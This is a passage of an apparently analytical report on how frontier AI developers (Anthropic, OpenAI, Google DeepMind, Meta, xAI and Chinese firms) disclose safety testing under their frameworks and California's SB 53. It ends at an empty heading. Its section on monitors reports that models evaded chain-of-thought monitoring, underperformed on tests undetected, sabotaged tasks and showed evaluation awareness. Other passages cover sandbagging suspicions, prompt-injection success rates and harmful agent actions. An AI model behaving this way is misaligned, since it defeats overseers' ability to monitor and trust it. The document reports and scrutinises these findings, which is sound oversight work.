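Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish its view of the risks, but requires it to delay only in limited circumstances that depend on what its competitors are doing.

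Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

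GovAI broadly accepted this reasoning. Its analysts thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. They added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

Critics focused on what Anthropic had given up. Mowshowitz, who had accused it of breaking promises, said flexibility was the new policy's basic design principle and expected the exact wording to matter less than usual. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode listed version 3 among his reasons to doubt the company, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin also criticised the Frontier Compliance Framework for having "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". If Calvin is right, a model like Model 2 falls mainly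 under the RSP, which no regulator directly enforces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included the company's support for SB 53, its extensive reports and its decision to delay Mythos.

Anthropic's argument about impossible safeguards is persuasive for the most extreme threats. A promise that a company expects to break gives false comfort, and revising it in advance is better than ignoring it later. But the argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop every unconditional commitment. It could have kept a promise to pause if, for example, its own report rated any of the four risks as high. Keeping that promise would have required Anthropic only to act on its own judgment, not to defeat the world's best hackers. Amodei's example of Mythos shows that the company will sometimes hold a model back, but outsiders can infer little from it about what the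 company would do under greater commercial pressure.

The new policy also leaves more to Anthropic's judgment. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had crossed an early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data. Under the RSP, however, Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable. The policy provides for an outside review roughly once a year, which covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its judgments were sound.

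### Do readers learn more from a schedule?

Readers learn more about the company from the Risk Reports than from reports on single models. A report on Opus 4.6 alone would probably not have mentioned contractors' chats with other models, and a system card for a released product would not normally describe an unreleased model. The Risk Reports also cover weapons and automated research, while the earlier sabotage reports covered only sabotage. Because the Risk Reports come at fixed intervals, Anthropic can't avoid one by deciding that its latest model isn't a big enough improvement.

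Customers may learn less about the model they are about to use. Opus 5 would almost certainly have qualified for its own sabotage report under the promise Anthropic made with Opus 4.5. But Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, nine days after the August report's coverage date, so the report did not have to cover it. Anthropic also did not have to write a separate analysis, because it judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than a model it had already assessed. If Anthropic publishes the next Risk Report on the last permitted day, customers will have used Opus 5 for almost seven months before the policy requires a full risk assessment that includes it.

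In the meantime, customers have the system card, which can refer to the latest Risk Report for the full reasoning, as the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 did. This saves them from reading another long report at every launch, but it depends on the company judging correctly that the old arguments still apply to the new model.

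## 2026: what OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish with their models

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework comparable to Anthropic's RSP, and both have published detailed safety documents with their strongest models. Their written commitments differ much more than the documents do. OpenAI promises to report on every major release, while Google's framework does not require it to publish anything when it releases a model.

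### What OpenAI promises

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff record test results in a Capabilities Report and planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.

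OpenAI promises to publish less than the committee receives. For "major deployments", it says, "We will release information about our Preparedness Framework results". That information includes the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each of the three areas, and OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also describes its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety".

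The framework does not define a major deployment or set a date. When OpenAI announced it in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed six earlier examples. One was deep research, whose card had come out about three weeks after the product, so "with" evidently does not mean at the same time. The framework is dated April 15, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". Since the promise covers only frontier models, OpenAI could make the same exception again.

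A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is stricter about timing. In it, OpenAI writes that it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". OpenAI names this document as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is close to SB 53's and far below that of the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 already requires a transparency report by launch day and also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a system card published three weeks after launch might now break the law in two ways.

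Much like Anthropic, OpenAI has one framework for regulators and another for its own, sometimes more ambitious, practice. OpenAI separates the two less clearly, though, because it writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices". That wording would help a prosecutor argue that California can enforce both.

### Cards that refer to other cards

OpenAI collects its release documents on a website, the Deployment Safety Hub. In autumn 2026, the documents listed on its front page included a system card for a cybersecurity model, an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card covering GPT-6.1 Terra, and a card for an image generator.

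Many of these cards are updates that have to be read with an earlier card. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, describes the model's safeguards as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a customer who wants the details has to read the cards for those two models. The Preparedness Framework permits this because it covers an update only if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses.

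In August 2026, OpenAI released an update for GPT-5.6 that kept the existing safeguards but, for the first time, included tests of how the models treat users under 18. Neither SB 53 nor either of OpenAI's frameworks required these tests, but OpenAI included them again in the GPT-6 Astra card a month later.

### The documents around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began publishing about Astra more than two weeks before releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on August 18, 2026, disclosed that the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It also described a new monitoring system that, by OpenAI's estimate, used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first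 OpenAI model to do so. It left the test details to the system card, which OpenAI released with the model on September 3.

| What OpenAI published | Which text called for it? |
|---|---|
| August 18 post on the training pause and monitoring | None |
| September 1 post on the Critical rating | None at that date; the rating had to appear at release |
| System card: cybersecurity results and safeguards | Preparedness Framework and SB 53 |
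| System card: Astra's ability to evade monitoring | Probably SB 53 |
| System card: safeguards for internal use | Arguably the Preparedness Framework |
| System card: tests on health questions and on users under 18 | None |
| Separate safety overview, covering the same points as the card's opening | None |

The fourth row depends on the Frontier Governance Framework, under which a model's ability to evade monitoring helps determine its risk level for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed Astra on that scale, California required a summary of the result. The Preparedness Framework is weaker here because it treats the undermining of safeguards as a research topic, on which OpenAI promises public summaries "where feasible".

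The two early posts gave outsiders some notice of the Critical rating, though customers and researchers had only two days between the firm announcement and the release. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

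By August 7, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the threshold. On August 18, it said it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting it. But when OpenAI announced the Critical rating on September 1, it still linked to the announcement of the framework's April 2025 version.

OpenAI can reply that it specified the safeguards elsewhere. *Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards required at the Critical level, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's files, stricter isolation, monitoring of all use with tools, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. This probably satisfies the framework's wording, because the framework does not say where OpenAI must set out the standard. But a standard written for a model that already exists is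 a weaker check than one fixed in advance, because when the company decides how much protection is enough, it already knows what the model can do and what it stands to lose from a delay.

The Astra card also has a change log. On September 9, OpenAI expanded its description of the limits of its alignment tests and removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI does not attribute any of the changes in the log to outside criticism. Readers can see from the log that the card they are citing may differ from the launch version, which is useful in disputes about what a company had disclosed by the day of release.

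### GPT-6.2 and self-improvement

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released externally to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework defines that level as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

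The card describes five tests that bear on the rating:

- finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, from their code and logs;
- writing small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model;
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget;
- building models for machine-learning competitions.

Mowshowitz reported a "huge jump" on the third. He thought the tests gave an adequate picture only when combined with what staff had learned from using the model. The definition supports this view, because it concerns the effect on OpenAI's researchers, which no benchmark measures directly.

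OpenAI had to publish the self-improvement rating, the results behind it and the safeguards. For this rating alone, the framework lists only one safeguard, strong security against theft and tampering. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened containment during training. It described how a research model could do damage, for example by altering test results or giving researchers a misleading account of an experiment. The framework does not clearly require that explanation, but without it a reader would struggle to see why a model that is good at engineering needs special safeguards.

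OpenAI also usefully included outside test results that disagree with its own. On OpenAI's High-level biology tests, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio, another outside group, found a mixture of gains and losses. SB 53 requires only a summary of how far outsiders took part, so OpenAI could probably have mentioned the testers and left out the disagreement. Readers would then have had no reason to question OpenAI's scores. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, but the groups may also have measured different skills.

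He also reports that OpenAI softened the self-improvement section on launch day. In his paraphrase, the wording changed from "is coming" to "might someday happen".

The word "externally" in OpenAI's claim also leaves open whether a model inside the company reached the High threshold earlier. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some systems that it deploys only internally, but the company promises public results only for "major deployments", and California keeps its summaries of internal risks confidential. Anthropic's policy requires it to include some unreleased models in its Risk Reports, which is how the public learned of Model 2. OpenAI has no clear equivalent. It published its post about GPT-6.1 Astra voluntarily, two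 days after California sued the company over its safety practices.

### What Google's framework leaves out

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated April 17, works similarly to OpenAI's framework. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. This version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. Google tests each new frontier model against both sets of levels before its first external release, apart from some low-risk trials.

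Google writes in its framework that it aims to "share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", but only if a model has reached a critical level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It "may also consider" telling other organisations. If a model reached a critical level but Google judged its protections adequate, the framework would not require Google to inform the public or any government, even when the model went on sale.

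Google's duties to publish therefore come from its public promises and from SB 53. It made promises to the White House and at Seoul, which its critics cited when the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. According to Fortune (2025), it made a similar promise under a G7 code. SB 53 requires Google to publish the law's four summaries with any new model that exceeds its threshold for computing power, as Google's flagship models very probably do.

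Google DeepMind says on its website that its safety reports contain full test results and its model cards contain summaries. This describes the company's practice at the time but does not commit it to publishing a report for its next model.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published as a separate safety report in November 2025, gives results for five kinds of risk and concludes that the model reached none of the critical levels. In cybersecurity, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from beginning to end. These results passed an "alert threshold", a warning that a later model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

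Safety ratings for two models can be misleading to compare if the developer changed its framework between them. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly better on a set of biology questions. The main reason appears to be that Google had revised its framework, which it said was now "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google disclosed the change and kept its safeguards in place, but a reader who compared only the two ratings might conclude that the newer model knew less about weapons.

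In early July 2026, outsiders had found no comparable report for Gemini 3.5, the next generation. On July 29, Google DeepMind's safety page, the obvious place for a customer to look, still listed a report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have published one for Gemini 3.5 elsewhere or after that date.

Google's framework doesn't require a report, so a missing one would not breach it. It would also be consistent with Google's 2025 statement that it would publish a full safety report "once per model family", provided that Gemini 3.5 belongs to the same family as Gemini 3. Under the framework, versions built mainly on the same foundational training run count as one model, and Google repeats the full assessment only when a new version is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier safety case. Outsiders usually can't check whether versions share a training run or whether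 a new one is more capable in that way.

Google published far more for Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the separate safety and security report. The card briefly covers training data, hardware, intended uses, known limitations and test results, and summarises the assessment of severe risks. The report contains the detailed results and three new assessments: how far Google DeepMind has automated its own research, how likely its models are to escape human control, and whether Argon is inclined to misbehave.

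With this division, a business choosing a model can read 14 pages in an hour, and a specialist can look up the evidence behind a sentence in the summary. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of such documents, approved of the arrangement. It also makes it unusually easy to see which material is required and which is optional, because the summary in the card might by itself satisfy most of SB 53's requirements. Google wrote that it "chose to expand" its reporting because advancing capabilities call for more transparency, but it could publish less for Gemini 5 without breaking its framework.

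Google's main conclusion is that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a tracked level for stealth and awareness of its own situation. Google said it had put safeguards in place in response. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it had defined a more precise category for models it could not rule out being *at* a critical level. Approaching a level is weaker than being at it, so this conclusion alone does not establish whether Argon belongs in that category.

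### Can the models hide from their monitors?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor, usually another AI system, searches that text for signs that the model plans to deceive someone or break a rule. Both companies report that their newest models have some ability to keep such plans out of the chain of thought.

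OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by instructing it to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately perform badly in a test without detection, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out certain acts of sabotage. It had more control over what it wrote than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI deserves credit for listing this decline among the seven most important facts about the launch. But it gave no rates in that summary, so a business deciding how far to rely on monitoring can't tell from it whether "sometimes" means one attempt in three or one in 300.

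OpenAI was clearer about the limits of its evidence. The results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to hide, so they show what the model can do when asked but provide little evidence of how often it would try on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It inferred that the danger may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model can hide a short plan more easily than a long one.

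Google reached a similar conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. Two companies testing different models have both found that evading monitoring is more difficult on harder tasks. That is somewhat reassuring about ambitious sabotage, but much less so about simple harmful acts such as leaking a password.

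Google's earlier report gives more exact numbers on a related question. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges that tested whether it could find out about its own circumstances, and 1 of 4 that tested whether it could act without detection. There were too few challenges to conclude much from these results. One more success on the stealth challenges would have doubled the score from 25% to 50%. The results table gives no figures for an earlier model, and it lists four stealth challenges without explanation, although Google writes elsewhere in the report that it uses five. Google called its methods in this area "nascent" and had not yet set a rule for accepting or rejecting a model based on them.

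Google also said that it avoids training its models directly against the monitors or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Anthropic had to correct its own account on this subject in 2025. Readers can't verify Google's statement, but it is specific enough for them to hold the company to it.

The trend at OpenAI continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Argon, too, was much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models, though Mowshowitz found mixed evidence on how much this affected its results.

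These two problems make each other harder to measure. One of OpenAI's tests measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of just doing the task. The test can count only the reasoning that the model writes down. If the count falls by half from one model to the next, the newer model may be thinking about its graders less often, or it may be thinking about them just as often but writing it down less. The second explanation is a serious possibility because OpenAI had found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating thoughts. In its September 9 revision, OpenAI renamed the measure "verbalized metagaming" and gave this limitation more prominence.

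According to their documents, neither OpenAI nor Google can rely on the chain of thought alone. Readers can't tell from these documents whose model is more likely to get past a monitor, because the companies used different tests and monitors, and each compared its model mainly with its own earlier ones.

### Comparisons that flatter the new model

The Argon report compares some of the model's results with those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and others with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz accused Google of picking whichever comparison put Argon ahead. He considered the section on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, the clearest case.

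Google may have left out some comparisons because it did not run every test on both older models. But if Argon does better than one and worse than the other, showing only the first comparison makes a mixed result look like an improvement. Google could clear this up by publishing columns for both older models and marking the tests it did not run.

Mowshowitz also complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. For instance, Google reports in the model card that the results of adversarial testing "satisfied required launch thresholds", but it does not give the thresholds, so a reader learns only that the model passed Google's own test. He found the descriptions of safeguards vague too, which he attributed to trade secrets. That is a legitimate reason to withhold how a filter works, but a weaker one for withholding the thresholds.

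OpenAI's comparisons have a different weakness, which is that some of its safety tests favour a new model even if it is no safer. The company partly explains this in the Astra card. It built one set of tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and another from prompts designed to get past earlier models' safeguards. Suppose two models each fail 10 of the same 100 prompts, but only one of those prompts is failed by both. The older model would score zero on a test made up of the ten prompts it failed, and the newer model would score 90%.

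OpenAI warns that the older models' low scores on the second set are "expected" for this reason. It took half of those prompts from an attacking system that it had not used in training. This helps to show that Astra had not merely memorized the attacks, but it does not make the comparison with older models fair. Another test is more convincing because the attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. Astra therefore faced attacks tailored to its own weaknesses, and it still did better than its predecessors.

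Astra resisted 99.79% of one type of attack, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI's summary gives only a relative figure for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, where Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the number of flags, readers of the summary cannot tell how often either model was flagged.

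## 2026: Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Meta published only a brief model card with Llama 4 in 2025. A year later, it published a 156-page safety report on its next flagship, Muse Spark. xAI released the first Grok 4 without a safety report. It now publishes model cards, though some focus on what the model does well. Mistral and three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, had not published a full safety framework by mid-2026. Some of these companies release open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which the developer cannot take back.

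### Meta's report on Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses three kinds of severe risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. With these safeguards, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower", the level its framework requires for release. The other two areas had that rating from the start.

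Meta compares Muse Spark with the same three rivals on most tests, including ones it did badly on. In simulations of an AI agent at work, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 51.4%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. On one benchmark, attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded in 11.7% of attempts against Muse Spark and 0.2% against Opus 4.6. A business can learn more from these two comparisons than from a statement that the model met Meta's internal standard.

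Apollo Research tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed. In Meta's own tests, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Meta found evidence that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, and none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities. That is fairly reassuring, although Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible.

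A second outside tester, the security company Irregular, published its own account. *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* credits the model with solid basic knowledge of hacking, but Meta reports that the model scored zero on Irregular's benchmark of longer, multi-stage attacks. Because Meta named Irregular, readers can compare the two accounts.

The assessment of severe risks takes up just over a third of the report. Much of the rest covers subjects that Meta's framework also calls for, such as resistance to attack and scheming. Meta also included personality questionnaires and interviews in which the model describes itself, though the framework's list of contents for these reports mentions neither.

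The report also has gaps. Meta gives no figures for its tests of everyday content safety, and it withholds details of some weapons safeguards so as not to weaken them. It also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help with *novel* biological weapons until a future deployment called for one, partly because Muse Spark had no API, the connection through which other companies' software can use a model. Meta now offers its newer Muse Wonder models through an API, so the full report on those models should show whether Meta has done the assessment.

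### Reports before, on and after release day

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises a preparedness report for each frontier release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". Meta has since followed three different timetables for publishing these reports.

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, but the report is dated April 28. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta posted on release day, describes the report as if it already existed, so an earlier version may have been available. If it was not, and if Muse Spark exceeds SB 53's computing threshold, Meta needed another document to comply with the law. The post summarises the risks and conclusions but does not mention outside evaluators, whose involvement the law requires large developers to describe.

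Meta had also given early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users before the general release. Its framework requires a preliminary assessment before such a trial, but Meta publishes the findings only with the later report. Meta could argue that a limited trial falls under SB 53's exception for development and evaluation, though that argument would be weaker for a larger trial.

Meta's evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) is dated July 9, the day the model was released. For Muse Wonder, in October, Meta published a model card first and promised a full report "soon" in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026), a term no easier to enforce than "timely". According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), the card covers the same three severe risks, and Meta again could not rule out high chemical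 and biological risk without safeguards.

### Why Meta changed

Meta's explanation is that more capable models need more advanced safety work, and its April post does not mention any law. But California's SB 53 had taken effect three months earlier, and parts of the new framework closely resemble it. Meta makes three promises that have counterparts in the law: to give reasons for redactions where it safely can, to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from internal use, and to let employees report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also notes that Meta and four other American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

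The law doesn't explain the report's length, since a few paragraphs might have met its requirements. Meta's framework also promises comparisons with rivals, a public specification of how each model should behave, and test results showing how well the model follows it, none of which the law requires.

The framework does not fully explain why Meta published the first report either. Meta says the framework introduced these reports, but it announced the framework and the first report together. Meta tested Muse Spark before releasing it, so much of the work behind the report must have come before the public promise. The framework explains why later models need reports, and California can enforce it if it is the one Meta publishes to comply with SB 53.

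Muse Spark also differed from Llama in being proprietary, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted. Outsiders could download Llama and examine it. Meta may have thought a closed model needed more documentation, but nothing it has published confirms this.

Most likely, the law required some kind of report and Meta chose to write a much longer one. Meta may not keep doing so. By October, it was citing a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which is a better starting point than the April text for checking its promises for Muse Wonder.

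### xAI's cards

In July 2025, Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025) criticised xAI for the omission. xAI later wrote a model card for Grok 4, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated November 17, refers to testing described in that earlier card. The Grok 4.1 card covers the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies in the model's behaviour, and abilities that could be used for both good and harm.

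xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, names the severe risks more clearly. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and also assesses the model's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI carried out the assessment of these abilities under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

xAI, by contrast, wrote in the Grok 4.5 card that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The company may still be testing for danger, and it may publish the summaries that SB 53 requires in another document. But a customer who expects every card to be a safety document could easily misread this one.

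In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI warns against using the model for high-stakes decisions in medicine, law or finance without human oversight. It also promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". This gives customers predictability but rules out one possible safeguard, passing a risky request to a weaker model without telling the user.

The trade news site Forkast complained of the "continued absence of a formal model card" for Grok 4.6. A card does exist, so either Forkast missed it or xAI published it after the article. The timing matters because SB 53 makes release day the deadline for publication.

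xAI's framework has a weakness that better cards would not fix. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of the company's thresholds to its decisions about release. If a framework does not specify what happens when a model crosses a line, there is little for the Attorney General to enforce.

### What the record shows

In the table, "none found" means that a search found no public document, though one may exist. "Not established" means it is unclear whether a public document or test exists.

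| Model | Document | Date | Severe risks tested | Outside tester | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Muse Spark | Safety and preparedness report | 20 days after release | Chemical and biological, cyber, loss of control | Apollo Research, Irregular | Meta's framework; SB 53* |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.1 | Evaluation report | Release day | As above | Irregular | As above |
| Meta Muse Wonder | Model card; full report promised, none found | Card by October 13 | As above | Not established | Meta's renamed framework; SB 53* |
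| xAI Grok 4.20 | System card | April 7, 2026; gap from release not established | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; manipulation; loss of control | Not established | xAI's framework; SB 53* |
| xAI Grok 4.6 | Model card | Not established | Not established | Not established | As above |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | EU AI Act |
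| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Chinese filing rules for public services |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | As above; probably the EU AI Act |
| Z.ai GLM series | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Chinese filing rules for public services |

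\* If the model exceeds the law's computing threshold.

The evidence about frameworks is firmer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published policies as of December 2025, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one.

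A company without a public framework may still do safety work. The institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and with having safety staff in both the Qwen team and a separate security team. It found that Z.ai had some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting the dangers of internal use. Neither finding shows how a particular model performed when tested for help with biological weapons.

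Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so European officials may hold a Model Report that its customers cannot read.

### What Chinese companies file with the state

China also requires developers to tell the government more than the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If such a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and how the algorithm works.

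China's cybersecurity standards committee described the assessment in a technical document issued in February 2024. Companies need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. They also need a set of questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025.

The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, and companies must display the model's name and filing number. The rules do not require companies to publish the assessment, so a DeepSeek user in China can check that the service has a filing number but cannot see how often the model failed.

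Chinese developers may test their models without publishing the results, but the state does not necessarily hold the equivalent of Meta's report. The 31 risks fall under headings such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of other people's rights, and none of the headings is about biological weapons or loss of human control. A company could pass with an excellent score without running the tests that take up most of Meta's assessment of severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said that complete deference to government guidance, as a strategy for highly advanced AI, is "complete passivity".

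Foreign laws may fill part of the gap, depending on how much computing power a model took to train. According to the newsletter Smol AI, Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 95 billion are active at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, which comes to 570 billion operations per token for this model. It would pass the EU's default threshold of 10^25 operations after about 17.5 trillion tokens, but would need about 175 trillion to pass California's.

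Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, an earlier generation, on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Qwen3.8-Max on the same amount of data would have taken roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the Californian one. This rough estimate leaves out some of the computing used in reinforcement learning, but it suggests that California may not require a transparency report for one of China's largest open models.

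### Open weights

Developers of open models often disclose technical facts that their closed rivals keep secret. For instance, the size of Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters, is public. A technical paper can also describe the architecture, the training method and the cost. These details help engineers run the model or build a better one, but they don't show whether it can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

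Open weights let others test a model's safety without the developer's permission. Meta tested several open models for its Muse Spark report because closed ones refused too many requests. In a test of social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, DeepSeek V3 scored 41.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 47.2 and Muse Spark 57.3. Meta published this safety evidence about two Chinese competitors whether or not they had published any themselves. In its tests of the practical obstacles to chemical and biological attacks, Meta identified the open models only as A, B and C, so readers cannot tell which is the most dangerous.

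This kind of scrutiny usually starts after the release, when open weights can no longer be withdrawn. Suppose Larkfield discovers, 20 days after a launch, that its new model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent. If the model is closed, Larkfield can block those questions the same afternoon or switch the model off. If the weights are open, Larkfield can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but thousands of other copies will still work, including any held by people who want that advice.

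Developers also cannot simply reuse a report on a closed model for an open one. Meta measured Muse Spark's refusals of chemical and biological requests on the complete system, including filters and monitoring that would not come with downloaded weights. It also left out tests of malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model to remove its refusals, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That was reasonable for Muse Spark as released, but malicious fine-tuning would be among the first things to test for an open version.

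Meta acknowledges part of this problem in its framework, which covers open as well as closed releases. It promises to update a preparedness report "promptly" if it opens the weights of a closed model, but even a prompt update is late if it follows the release. Meta could instead promise to finish the fine-tuning tests and publish the results before anyone can download the model.

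## August to December 2026: outside assessments that test developers' claims

Developers run most of the tests in their own release documents, and readers usually cannot repeat them. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53, so outside checks depend largely on what companies allow. In November 2026, METR and Anthropic published separate answers, within days of each other, to whether AI progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. METR had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Anthropic gave its answer in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

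### How METR measured the pace

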